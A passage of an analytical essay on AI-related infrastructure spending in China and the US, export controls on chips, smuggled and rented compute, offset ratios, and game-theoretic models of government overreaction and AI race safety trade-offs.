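| June 2026 | 2 trillion | Data centres, without private firms such as Alibaba | Five years |
| July 2026 | 4 trillion | Computing power networks | 2026–2030 |
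| August 2026 | 25 trillion | Six networks, including water, power and computing | Five years |
| September 2026 | 3.8 trillion | Information infrastructure | To 2030 |

The 2022 total comes from China Daily's *China plans major hike in big data investment* (2022). It is larger than the 2 trillion of 2025 and 2026, though "related fields" may cover a lot. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports the July figure. The economic planning agency, which gave that figure, said computing power depends mainly on investment by enterprises. This need not contradict Bloomberg, because enterprises include state-owned ones such as China Mobile. The September total, reported in the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026), comes from the industry ministry and probably overlaps with the planning agency's.

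The 25 trillion yuan figure is the least useful for measuring AI spending, because it includes water pipes, sewers and warehouses. When officials announced it, the planning agency was still working out how to finance the six networks, according to Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026). The annual rate is also unclear. The agency's head had estimated more than 7 trillion yuan for 2026 alone (Henan government's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026)), which would come to more than 35 trillion over five years, but his estimate also covered "related key areas".

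To get from such a headline to new public spending, let *H* be the announced sum, *n* the number of years, *s* the share that the state pays, *o* the share that older plans already covered and *r* the share that is eventually spent. Then

new public spending per year = (*H*/*n*) × *s* × (1 − *o*) × *r*.

For the June 2026 plan, *H*/*n* is 400 billion yuan. The other values are unknown, but suppose that the state pays 60 per cent, older plans already covered half, and officials carry out 80 per cent. New public spending is then 96 billion yuan a year, or about $14 billion, compared with the headline total of $295 billion. Some of that new spending might not be a response to export controls, since the AI boom might have led Beijing to spend it anyway.

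The record of East Data, West Computing suggests that *r* can be low. According to the consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026), the programme had mobilised more than $28 billion by February 2026. That is roughly 200 billion yuan, or six months of investment at the rate expected in 2022. The $28 billion may be based on a narrower definition of investment, which could explain part of the gap. Some projects were cancelled and others stood partly idle.

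China has nevertheless built a lot of computing capacity. Its capacity for AI reached 2,185 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) in June 2026, 177 per cent more than a year before, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). China could meet the industry ministry's 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops even if growth slowed to about 40 per cent a year. These figures are hard to compare with other countries' because the same chip gets a higher score when it works with less precise numbers.

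### How much guidance funds have invested

Chinese government guidance funds have 7.7 trillion yuan, or about $1.1 trillion, in committed capital. Wang takes this figure from the research company Zero2IPO and says in a footnote that it is the total registered capital of 2,178 funds at the end of 2024. Some of these funds finance ordinary infrastructure through partnerships with private companies. The other 2,023 had aimed to raise 10.39 trillion yuan and had commitments for 6.44 trillion, or 62 per cent of their target.

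Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for the money that investors have paid into government funds. The best source on what the funds then invested is a study by the economists Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, who traced money from 1,863 government funds through intermediate funds to companies. They found that government funds invested $912 billion over a decade, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI.

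This is odd, because 6.44 trillion yuan is only about $895 billion. A fund can't normally invest more than its investors promised, and the study's data end a year earlier. The two sources cover different sets of funds, and some funds may have sold shares and reinvested the proceeds. The tracing may also have included money from other investors in the intermediate funds. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't show that the funds have spent everything.

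The amount that went to AI is smaller and also uncertain. SCCEI puts it at 23 per cent, or $210 billion. Stanford's AI Index puts it at $184 billion for 2000 to 2023, according to China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. Even if the whole $184 billion was paid out in the last ten of those years, the average was about $18 billion a year. The estimate also depends on what counts as AI. SCCEI mentions 1.4 million "AI-related" companies, but the researchers identified only about 9,000 AI companies from keywords in business registrations.

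Local governments created an average of 238 such funds a year from 2013 to 2018 and 115 a year after that. The slowdown began in 2019, the year of the Huawei listing. SCCEI attributes it to a weaker economy and stricter rules on what the funds could buy. The newer funds may be larger, but these counts are not evidence that American pressure caused a surge in new funds.

State money has also replaced private money. Foreign investors took part in 55 per cent of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 and about 20 per cent in 2023. Chinese rules reduced domestic private funding as well. In 2024, state-owned investors provided 82 per cent of new contributions to venture funds, but total fundraising was the lowest in almost a decade. A study that looked only at the state's share would report a surge even though the companies had less to spend.

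Much of this investment is closer to a loan than a subsidy. Wang reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a clause that makes the company buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a deadline for going public. In about two thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. A state fund that enforces the clause gets its money back, so adding its original investment to grants would overstate the subsidy.

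### Intel's factories and Stargate

Western governments and companies also announce sums that later shrink. In June 2023, Germany agreed to give Intel €9.9 billion towards two chip factories in Magdeburg, which Intel expected to cost more than €30 billion. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, before building the factories. An uncorrected database of announced subsidies would still include the €9.9 billion as one of the largest chip subsidies in Europe.

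Intel did start building in Ohio. In January 2022 it promised to invest more than $20 billion in two factories there and start production in 2025, and said the total could reach $100 billion. In February 2025 it delayed the opening of the first factory to 2030 or 2031, and that July it slowed construction again. The company blamed weak demand for its chips, which factory subsidies cannot increase.

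The size of the American subsidy to Intel also depends on the step and the type of support counted. In March 2024 the Commerce Department proposed up to $8.5 billion in grants and up to $11 billion in loans, often reported as a total of almost $20 billion. The final award in November 2024 was $7.9 billion in grants, and Intel chose not to take the loans. By August 2025 it had received $2.2 billion. The government then used the unpaid $5.7 billion, along with money from a defence programme, to buy about a tenth of the company.

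Stargate is a private plan that the US government helped to publicise. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle presented it at the White House in January 2025. They intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, $100 billion of it "immediately". In September 2025 they named five more sites and said that planned investment had passed $400 billion. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun to operate by then, but most of the investment was still only planned. Some Stargate spending could also be counted twice, because a data centre that Oracle builds for OpenAI can appear in Oracle's capital expenditure and again in OpenAI's promises to pay for compute.

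Chinese announcements are therefore not unusual in overstating what will happen. But it is easier to find out what became of Intel's plans, because the company has to tell its shareholders, whereas Chinese local governments and their funds publish much less.

### What companies spent in 2025 and 2026

Company accounts are the best evidence of money spent on AI infrastructure. Estimates still differ because researchers include different companies and the 2026 figures are forecasts.

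| Estimate | Chinese companies, 2025 | Chinese companies, 2026 | US companies, 2025 | US companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | $65 billion | About $140 billion | – | Over $785 billion |
| Capital Group | $57 billion | $118 billion | $425 billion | $791 billion |

Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* gives the estimates by Moody's, a rating agency, and Lee's *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* gives those by Capital Group, an investment company. Capital Group estimates that American companies spent 7.5 times as much as Chinese ones in 2025 and will spend 6.7 times as much in 2026.

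Rhodium, which added up data centre spending company by company, finds a larger gap. It estimates that American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. The ratios may differ partly because total capital expenditure also includes offices, warehouses and other assets. In *Who’s winning the AI race?*, Aberdeen Investments puts the spending of Chinese technology companies since 2022 at only about $67 billion, little more than Moody's gives for 2025 alone. It warns that such figures may miss state telecommunications companies and many smaller firms.

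Moody's 2026 forecast for China depends heavily on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which plans to spend up to $70 billion, half of the forecast total. The $70 billion figure comes from a Bloomberg report, and outsiders can't easily check it because ByteDance isn't publicly traded.

Alibaba's spending is easier to follow. In February 2025 it announced a plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years. It spent 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, according to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland. It spent another 67.7 billion from April to June. If all of this counts towards the plan, Alibaba had spent 51 per cent of the total after 15 of the 36 months, so it is ahead of schedule. The spending has also strained its finances. Its profit fell by 75 per cent in the April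 to June quarter, and it then raised about $10.2 billion by selling new shares.

According to Huanqiu's article, Tencent announced in May 2020 that it would put 500 billion yuan into digital infrastructure over five years, but its annual reports show capital expenditure of roughly 190 billion yuan from 2020 to 2024. Even if the promise included research or rented equipment, a forecast of capital expenditure based on it would have been far too high.

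Tencent's spending has since risen sharply, and its latest accounts give two different figures for it. Eastmoney's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026) puts capital expenditure for the third quarter of 2026 at 81.4 billion yuan, including land, offices and intellectual property. Tencent paid out 65.1 billion yuan in cash for capital expenditure that quarter, 226 per cent more than a year earlier (DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026)). The two figures can differ because a company may record equipment before paying for it, or pay before the equipment arrives. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Tencent told investors that prepayments under long-term contracts had made its cash spending abnormally high in the second and third quarters, and that this spending would stay near its peak through 2027.

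Quarterly spending can jump. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 64.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and about 132 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in the second. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent $164.9 billion in the second quarter.

Rising prices also account for some of the growth. BOFIT reports that the value of China's chip imports rose by 58 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, while the volume rose by about 8 per cent. The average price therefore rose by about 46 per cent, partly because memory became much more expensive and perhaps also because buyers chose better chips.

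### Private money and government responses

Most spending on AI infrastructure in both the United States and China is private, because the companies that build data centres expect to earn money from them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can sell computing power worldwide and have large profits from other businesses to invest. US federal contracts for AI had reached only about $7.2 billion by March 2026, according to Brookings Institution data that Lee cites. The state plays a larger part in China, but even if Beijing spent the whole 2 trillion yuan evenly over five years, its $60 billion a year would be about half of what Capital Group expects Chinese technology companies to spend in 2026.

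A government is responsible for private spending only to the extent that it caused that spending. Moody's notes that Chinese regional governments offer data centre builders land, infrastructure subsidies, tax relief and faster approvals. Suppose a company spends 100 on a data centre and a city covers 10 of that. The accounts show public spending of 10 whether or not the company would have built the data centre without the city's help. If it would have built it anyway, the city caused no extra investment. The city caused the full investment of 100 only if the company would otherwise have built nothing.

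State telecommunications companies are harder to classify. China Mobile sells services and has private shareholders, but the government controls it and could order it to build unprofitable data centres. Researchers should count its spending separately. Otherwise, giving China Mobile a project that Alibaba would have done will look like a rise in public spending if China Mobile is counted as public, and won't show up at all if it is counted as private.

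American companies' spending gives a rough idea of what Chinese companies might have spent without the controls. If American companies had still been outspending Chinese ones on data centres by five to one in 2025, as they did in 2022 and 2023, Chinese companies would have spent twice as much that year as they did. This shortfall is the opposite of what a backlash would produce, and it is consistent with a ban that kept companies from buying the chips they wanted.

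The comparison is weak, though. It is a difference-in-differences with one country in each group, and the October 2022 rules already applied in the base period. American companies also had more reason to expand, since Chinese cloud companies earn 90 to 95 per cent of their revenue at home and compete fiercely on price. Some Chinese companies also rented compute abroad, and their capital expenditure does not include that spending.

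The pattern changed in 2026, when Capital Group expects spending to grow by 107 per cent at Chinese companies and 86 per cent at American ones. If Chinese spending grew at the American rate, it would reach $106 billion instead of $118 billion. The extra $12 billion could reflect a larger supply of Chinese chips, stockpiling, or a boom that started later in China than in the United States. None of these requires a decision by the Chinese government, although its limits on H200 imports affected which chips the companies bought.

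### Why official figures mislead and which to use

Chinese officials have domestic reasons to announce large sums. Xinhua presents the six networks as a way to expand demand and stabilise growth, and Huanqiu described digital infrastructure in much the same terms in 2022. Banks and companies learn from a large target which industries the government will favour, so the target may attract money even if the government budgets little. Wang describes how provinces and cities then adjust their own funds to match Beijing's priorities. Local officials usually move to another post within three to five years, so they gain from projects that look impressive quickly.

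Governments can also announce large sums to influence foreign rivals. In the contest model, a spending commitment deters a rival. A government that cannot afford that commitment might try to get the same effect with an announcement. This works only if the rival believes the announcement, and it can backfire if the rival is close behind.

Governments also have reasons to hide spending. Other countries can answer a visible subsidy with tariffs, as the United States did in 2018. Cheap loans, low land prices and orders to buy Chinese chips attract less attention than grants and don't appear as chip subsidies in the budget. Military spending on AI may be secret. Budget figures for chip support are therefore probably too low, even though headline plans are probably too high, so researchers can't correct Chinese figures by reducing them all.

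The right data depend on the variable being modelled. To measure a government's spending response, a modeller needs yearly public outlays, meaning grants, tax relief, the value of cheap loans, and the money that state funds have actually invested, with investments recorded separately from grants. If only a commitment is available, spreading it over the fund's expected life and testing several drawdown rates is better than assigning the whole amount to the year of the announcement. For private spending, the best starting point is cash payments for capital expenditure, minus prepayments where companies report them. The contest model also requires a measure of capability, based on data about working chips and data centres rather than spending in yuan.

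A model of how a government reacts to its rival should include the rival's announcements. Officials in Washington decided on the November 2026 rule without knowing what China would spend in 2027. In Richardson's equations, the rival's spending should then be the amount that officials believed at the time, which may be closer to the announced sum than to the amount actually spent. A model that uses actual spending both to measure what one government spends and to explain how the other reacts could miss a reaction to announced money that was never spent.

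## Whether extra spending replaces the lost chips

In the contest model, a rival can spend more after an export control and still have less computing power than before. How much less depends on what the money can buy. China can pay for factories, engineers and electricity, but it can't quickly buy the best lithography machines, fast memory or experience in making large chips. Chinese companies therefore also spend on stockpiles, older machines, rented computing power and AI models that need fewer chips.

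### Why money turns into chips slowly

Even companies that face no export controls can't get all the AI chips they want. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute, because new factories take years to build.

Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC will probably also stay at 5 to 7 nanometres until at least the end of the decade, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. SMIC has to expose each layer of a chip several times, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production still fits only half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

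AI chips are also large, which makes them more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random with density *d*, a chip of area *A* has no defects with probability *e*^(−*dA*). Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip and assumes that 70 per cent are usable. The defect density is then about 0.0026 per square millimetre, so only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would be usable. A second factory with the same defect density would double both the output and the waste. Engineers lower the density by making chips and tracing the causes of defects, which takes time whatever the budget.

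High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, is currently an even tighter limit. The United States has restricted it since December 2024, and only two South Korean companies and one American company make it in large quantities. Epoch AI uses a forecast that the Chinese memory maker CXMT will raise its production of this memory from 5,000 wafers (silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even with that increase, Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using Chinese memory alone, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

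New chips also need mature software. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Spending has achieved more in flash memory, which depends less on advanced lithography. In 2019, before any significant US control applied to the Chinese manufacturer YMTC, the company and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to replace American equipment, CSIS reports. The United States put YMTC on the Entity List in 2022. The company recovered with the help of Chinese toolmakers, which reportedly supplied more than half of its machines, and it had 13 per cent of the world flash market in early 2026, according to Rhodium Group. *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner 2026) found a similar pattern among Chinese toolmakers as a whole, which gained market share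 in 2025 but remained weak in lithography.

### Stockpiles and older machines

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the ban on it took effect. That is enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about half of them with a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can supply. Another 430,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 80,000 would use newly smuggled memory, and only 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will have to find new memory for more than a quarter of its chips to keep output from falling.

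Chinese chipmakers stockpiled foreign machines too. In July 2024 the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM expected their sales to China to fall because customers were still struggling to "digest" earlier purchases. CSIS infers that many machines had probably not yet been installed, so the money spent on them had not yet produced any chips. Rhodium Group finds that in the seven quarters after the second quarter of 2024, sales in China by the five leading foreign suppliers fell at an average rate of 3 per cent a year, while sales by the five largest Chinese suppliers grew by 36 per cent a year.

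China still spends more on chipmaking equipment than any other country, and will continue to do so, according to an industry forecast in China Money Network's *China Leads Growth Surge in Global Semiconductor Equipment Sales* (2026). Most of the money goes to foreign companies. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* that Chinese toolmakers' 35 per cent share is a share of installed machines, and that they receive only about 23 per cent of what Chinese companies pay for new equipment.

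Chinese chip-tool makers have record orders into 2027, but a shortage of components could also delay deliveries, according to Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*. Revenue at nine of ten listed toolmakers grew by 14 to 49 per cent in the first half of 2026, but Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that their profit margins mostly did not rise.

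Stockpiled machines need spare parts and servicing. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would force the Netherlands and Japan to restrict both for controlled equipment in Chinese factories. Rhodium Group expects that without this support the machines would deteriorate and eventually fail.

Many of the machines that China can buy freely make older types of chip. China's share of world production of these chips rose from 32 per cent in 2023 to 40 per cent in 2025. Older chips are useful in cars and robots but can't replace AI accelerators.

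### Domestic, smuggled and rented chips

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates how much compute Chinese companies have from each source.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
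| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million. A separate estimate in the same newsletter, based on the needs of Chinese AI services, is nearly the same. Rented compute is the largest source but also one of the least certain, since American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. On these figures, renting adds 56 per cent to the compute that Chinese companies own. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, similarly calculates that even a modest share of American cloud compute could add more than 60 per cent. The November 2026 rule threatens this rented compute.

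Estimates of smuggling differ even more. Epoch AI added up public allegations and counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That would be enough for roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and cooling. Newer chips would deliver more compute for the same power.

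Forecasts for Chinese chips depend on yields and on how factories divide their capacity. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough logic chips for 1.2 million Ascend accelerators in 2027 if yields are poor and a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity goes to Ascend. If half the chips are usable and half the capacity goes to Ascend, it could make enough for more than 6 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Turning these logic chips into finished accelerators also requires enough memory.

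Companies can also spend money on reducing the compute they need. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less computation. The paper describes this as an association, and the worldwide rise of large language models also gave researchers reasons to work on these topics.

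Nobody has a good measure of how many chips such methods replace. Rhodium Group reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 3 to 14 months since 2023, and the performance gap narrowed even while the gap in data centre spending grew. But better methods are only one explanation, since Chinese developers have also evaded controls and trained models on the outputs of American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that compute was still the main gap. He said the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers lacked the compute to go beyond tens of billions.

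### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) compares two directions for US policy using the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies.

In the first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach, and Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the licences for H200 exports.

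| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | 2030, fast Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely end up somewhere between the two policies, both because officials fear Chinese retaliation and because technology executives' influence in the White House rises and falls. It also argues that either policy can work only if the government first stops smuggling and unregulated rental.

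The results for 2027 depend mainly on access to foreign chips, because Chinese factories can't expand much by then, but a company can lose rented compute as soon as its contract ends. ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute is 36 per cent of the Chinese total. Losing all of it would increase the American lead in compute from 6 times to about 9 times. Chinese companies would also add fewer chips if they could no longer smuggle them or import H200s, while American companies kept buying.

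By 2030, Chinese factories matter about as much as foreign access. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute in every case. With strict enforcement, Chinese companies then have 6 units if domestic chip production grows slowly and 20 if it grows fast. With a transactional policy, they have 20 and 33. Fast growth therefore adds 13 or 14 units under either policy, and foreign access adds 13 or 14 units at either speed. (The United States might actually have somewhat less compute under the transactional policy, because chips are scarce and some would go to Chinese customers.)

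The scenarios treat the speed of Chinese chip growth as an input. Whether strict controls themselves speed it up is what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the probability of fast growth under the transactional policy and *q* the probability under strict enforcement. China's expected compute in 2030 is then about

20 + 13*p* under the transactional policy and 6 + 14*q* under strict enforcement.

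In the extreme case, Chinese production is certain to grow slowly without strict enforcement and certain to grow fast with it, so *p* is 0 and *q* is 1. Chinese companies then have 20 units under both policies. In every other case, they have less under strict enforcement. On Rhodium's numbers, a backlash could cancel the benefit of strict enforcement by 2030, but it couldn't leave China with more compute than it would otherwise have unless Chinese production grew even faster than in the fast case.

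China could have 20 units under either policy, but the results after 2030 could be very different. Under strict enforcement, most of China's compute would come from its own factories, which could keep expanding. American companies would supply much of it under the transactional policy, and Washington could still cut off that supply.

### The offset ratio

An offset ratio is the share of the lost compute that induced domestic production has made good by a given year. Let *L*(*t*) be the compute that the rival loses to a control in year *t*, after any smuggling and rental. Let *D*₁(*t*) be the compute that its own industry produces that year, and *D*₀(*t*) what that industry would have produced without the control. The offset ratio by year *T* is

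*Ω*(*T*) = Σ[*D*₁(*t*) − *D*₀(*t*)] / Σ*L*(*t*),

where both sums run from the first year of the control to year *T*. If the ratio is above one, the rival has gained more compute than it lost.

In this invented example, the rival loses 100 units every year. Its extra domestic production starts at zero and grows steadily as factories open and yields improve.

| Year | Compute lost that year | Extra domestic production that year | Offset ratio to date |
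|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 3% |
| 3 | 100 | 15 | 7% |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 15% |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 28% |
| 6 | 100 | 120 | 43% |
| 7 | 100 | 160 | 60% |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 78% |
| 9 | 100 | 240 | 96% |
| 10 | 100 | 280 | 114% |

After three years, the rival has regained only 7 per cent of what it lost, and the control has clearly worked. After ten years, it has gained more than it lost and has an industry that keeps producing. An evaluation in year 3 would not capture this later gain, even though most of the factories behind it might already be under construction.

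The example assumes that the annual loss stays the same, but foreign chips improve, so the rival would have bought more compute each year. If the loss grew by 40 per cent a year from the same starting point, the same domestic production would replace only 16 per cent of it after ten years. A control can therefore keep working while the target's industry grows very quickly, as long as the blocked technology improves even faster.

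The Institute for Progress estimated that US rules could permit exports of up to a million advanced chips to China in 2026, mostly H200s, and that these chips would provide about four times as much compute as the chips China could make that year. If a control blocked all these exports, Chinese production that year could offset at most about 25 per cent of the lost compute, and only if the control had caused all of that production.

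Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is much higher, at 880,000 H100-equivalents. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so this would raise the limit to 88 per cent. But more than a third of the Huawei chips in that estimate contain stockpiled or smuggled memory. Without any controls, Chinese companies could also have bought Nvidia's newer chips, which are several times as powerful, so the real loss is larger than a million H200s.

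*D*₀, what the industry would have produced without the control, is the hardest term to estimate. CSIS collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found very fast growth both before and after the US controls, with a slight slowdown after 2021. CSIS suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 gave China a stronger motive to replace foreign machines while its toolmakers could still buy American parts and expertise. The controls of 2022 and 2023 removed much of that access when the motive was already about as strong as it could get. CSIS does not consider this proven, since stockpiling of foreign machines could also explain the slowdown. If CSIS's explanation is right, the earlier controls induced more domestic production than the later ones.

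### Decisive time or a lasting competitor

Supporters of strict controls think the next few years matter most. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the United States is far ahead and mainly has to "avoid squandering" its advantage. One reason is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If this soon works without human help, the country ahead at that point may gain a lead that others can't close. A larger lead would also let American developers slow down for safety without falling behind. On this view, a ratio of 12 instead of 6 in 2027 matters a great deal, even if it falls to 5 by 2030.

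Opponents of tighter controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, see self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. They expect tighter controls to speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste the chance to keep China dependent on American compute. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports on a study that supports part of this argument. If AI develops gradually over decades, a few years of scarcity matter less than a Chinese chip industry that sells worldwide.

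Forecasts of total Chinese chip output don't help much in deciding between these views. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which argues for keeping the controls, expects Huawei's output to fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, even on generous assumptions. An opponent of the controls could accept that forecast and point to later years. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 to between 12 and 18 million in 2030. That would still be only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but China's chip industry would be very different from today's. Huawei also plans to start stacking layers of logic in its AI chips in 2030, which could partly compensate for its lack of advanced lithography.

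Forecasts would be more useful if they were conditional on US policy. Forecasters could estimate how much high-bandwidth memory CXMT will make in 2030 if the current controls stay in force, and how much if Washington lifts the controls on finished chips in 2027. The difference between the two estimates is the induced production in the offset ratio. People who think the controls create a lasting competitor should expect a large difference, and people who think China would build the industry anyway should expect almost none.

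The two sides should also disagree about dates and about how much a compute lead matters. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development by 2028 has good reason to accept a higher offset ratio in 2035 than someone who expects this in 2040 or never. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts the current American lead at about seven times the compute but only six to nine months in model quality. If supporters of strict controls are right, doubling the compute lead should lengthen the model lead considerably within a year or two. If Chinese developers stay six to nine months behind with half as much compute, the controls will have gained very little time.

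## When a spending response becomes an overreaction

Governments must set their budgets before they know which of these forecasts is right, so some will spend too much. A government overreacts if it spends more than it would if it knew its rival's true capability and intentions. By this definition, China could greatly increase its chip budget after an export control without overreacting. It could also waste a lot of money without overreacting, since even a government that knows everything about its rival can build a data centre in the wrong place.

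### Mistaken beliefs in the contest model

In the contest model, suppose a government values the prize at 100 and pays 1 for each unit of capability, while its rival has a fixed 10 units. The government's best reply is to buy √(100 × 10) − 10, or about 21.6 units. If it misjudges the rival's capability, it buys a different amount, but its chance of winning still depends on the rival's true level.

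| What the government believes the rival has | What it spends | Its actual expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 21.6 | 46.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 46.4 |
| 64 | 16 | 45.5 |

The government spends too much if it believes the rival has between 10 and about 47 units. If it believes the rival has more than that, it spends too little, because it thinks the contest is mostly lost. Exaggerated reports of a rival's progress can therefore discourage a government as well as alarm it. Whatever the government believes about the rival's capability, it never spends more than 25, which is 16 per cent more than the right amount.

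A mistake about intentions can have a larger effect. If the government wrongly thinks that a victorious rival would threaten it, and so values the prize at 200 instead of 100, it spends 34.7, or 61 per cent too much. Chinese officials face this kind of uncertainty. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) describes how American officials presented the October 2022 rules as a way to hold back China's military, while some analysts saw an attempt to stop China from becoming an advanced economy. A Chinese official who agrees with those analysts has reason to spend more than one who accepts the American officials' explanation.

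The government loses fairly little from such mistakes, because the extra spending also improves its chance of winning. It loses 0.3 by spending 25 and 3.8 by spending 34.7. The rival loses more, as its chance of winning falls from 32 per cent to 29 and 22 per cent respectively. If the rival responds by spending more, both countries lose from the mistake.

Outsiders can rarely tell an overreaction from a well-informed decision. A government that spends 25 when its rival has 10 units may believe the rival has 25, or it may know the true level and value the prize at 122.5. Only its internal estimates could show which explanation is right, and governments usually keep those secret for decades.

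AI makes a rival's capabilities even harder to judge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Companies also use their best AI systems internally before releasing them, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in a model of competing developers. Kot writes that foreigners struggle to separate civilian from military AI in a country where the state has power over companies and the two industries overlap. He argues that this ambiguity is partly why Washington went from blocking sales to particular military users to restricting advanced chips for all of China.

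Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence first. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, a programme on that scale could be an overreaction, at least insofar as it was meant to beat China.

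### Haste and safety

A government can also overreact without spending more, by cutting safety work to finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

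If no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. But it also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so

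*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

Teams therefore take more care when skill matters more than shortcuts (a large *μ*), and less care when they are more hostile or there are more of them.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams cut the most corners. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader that is barely ahead then takes almost no precautions. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

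| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
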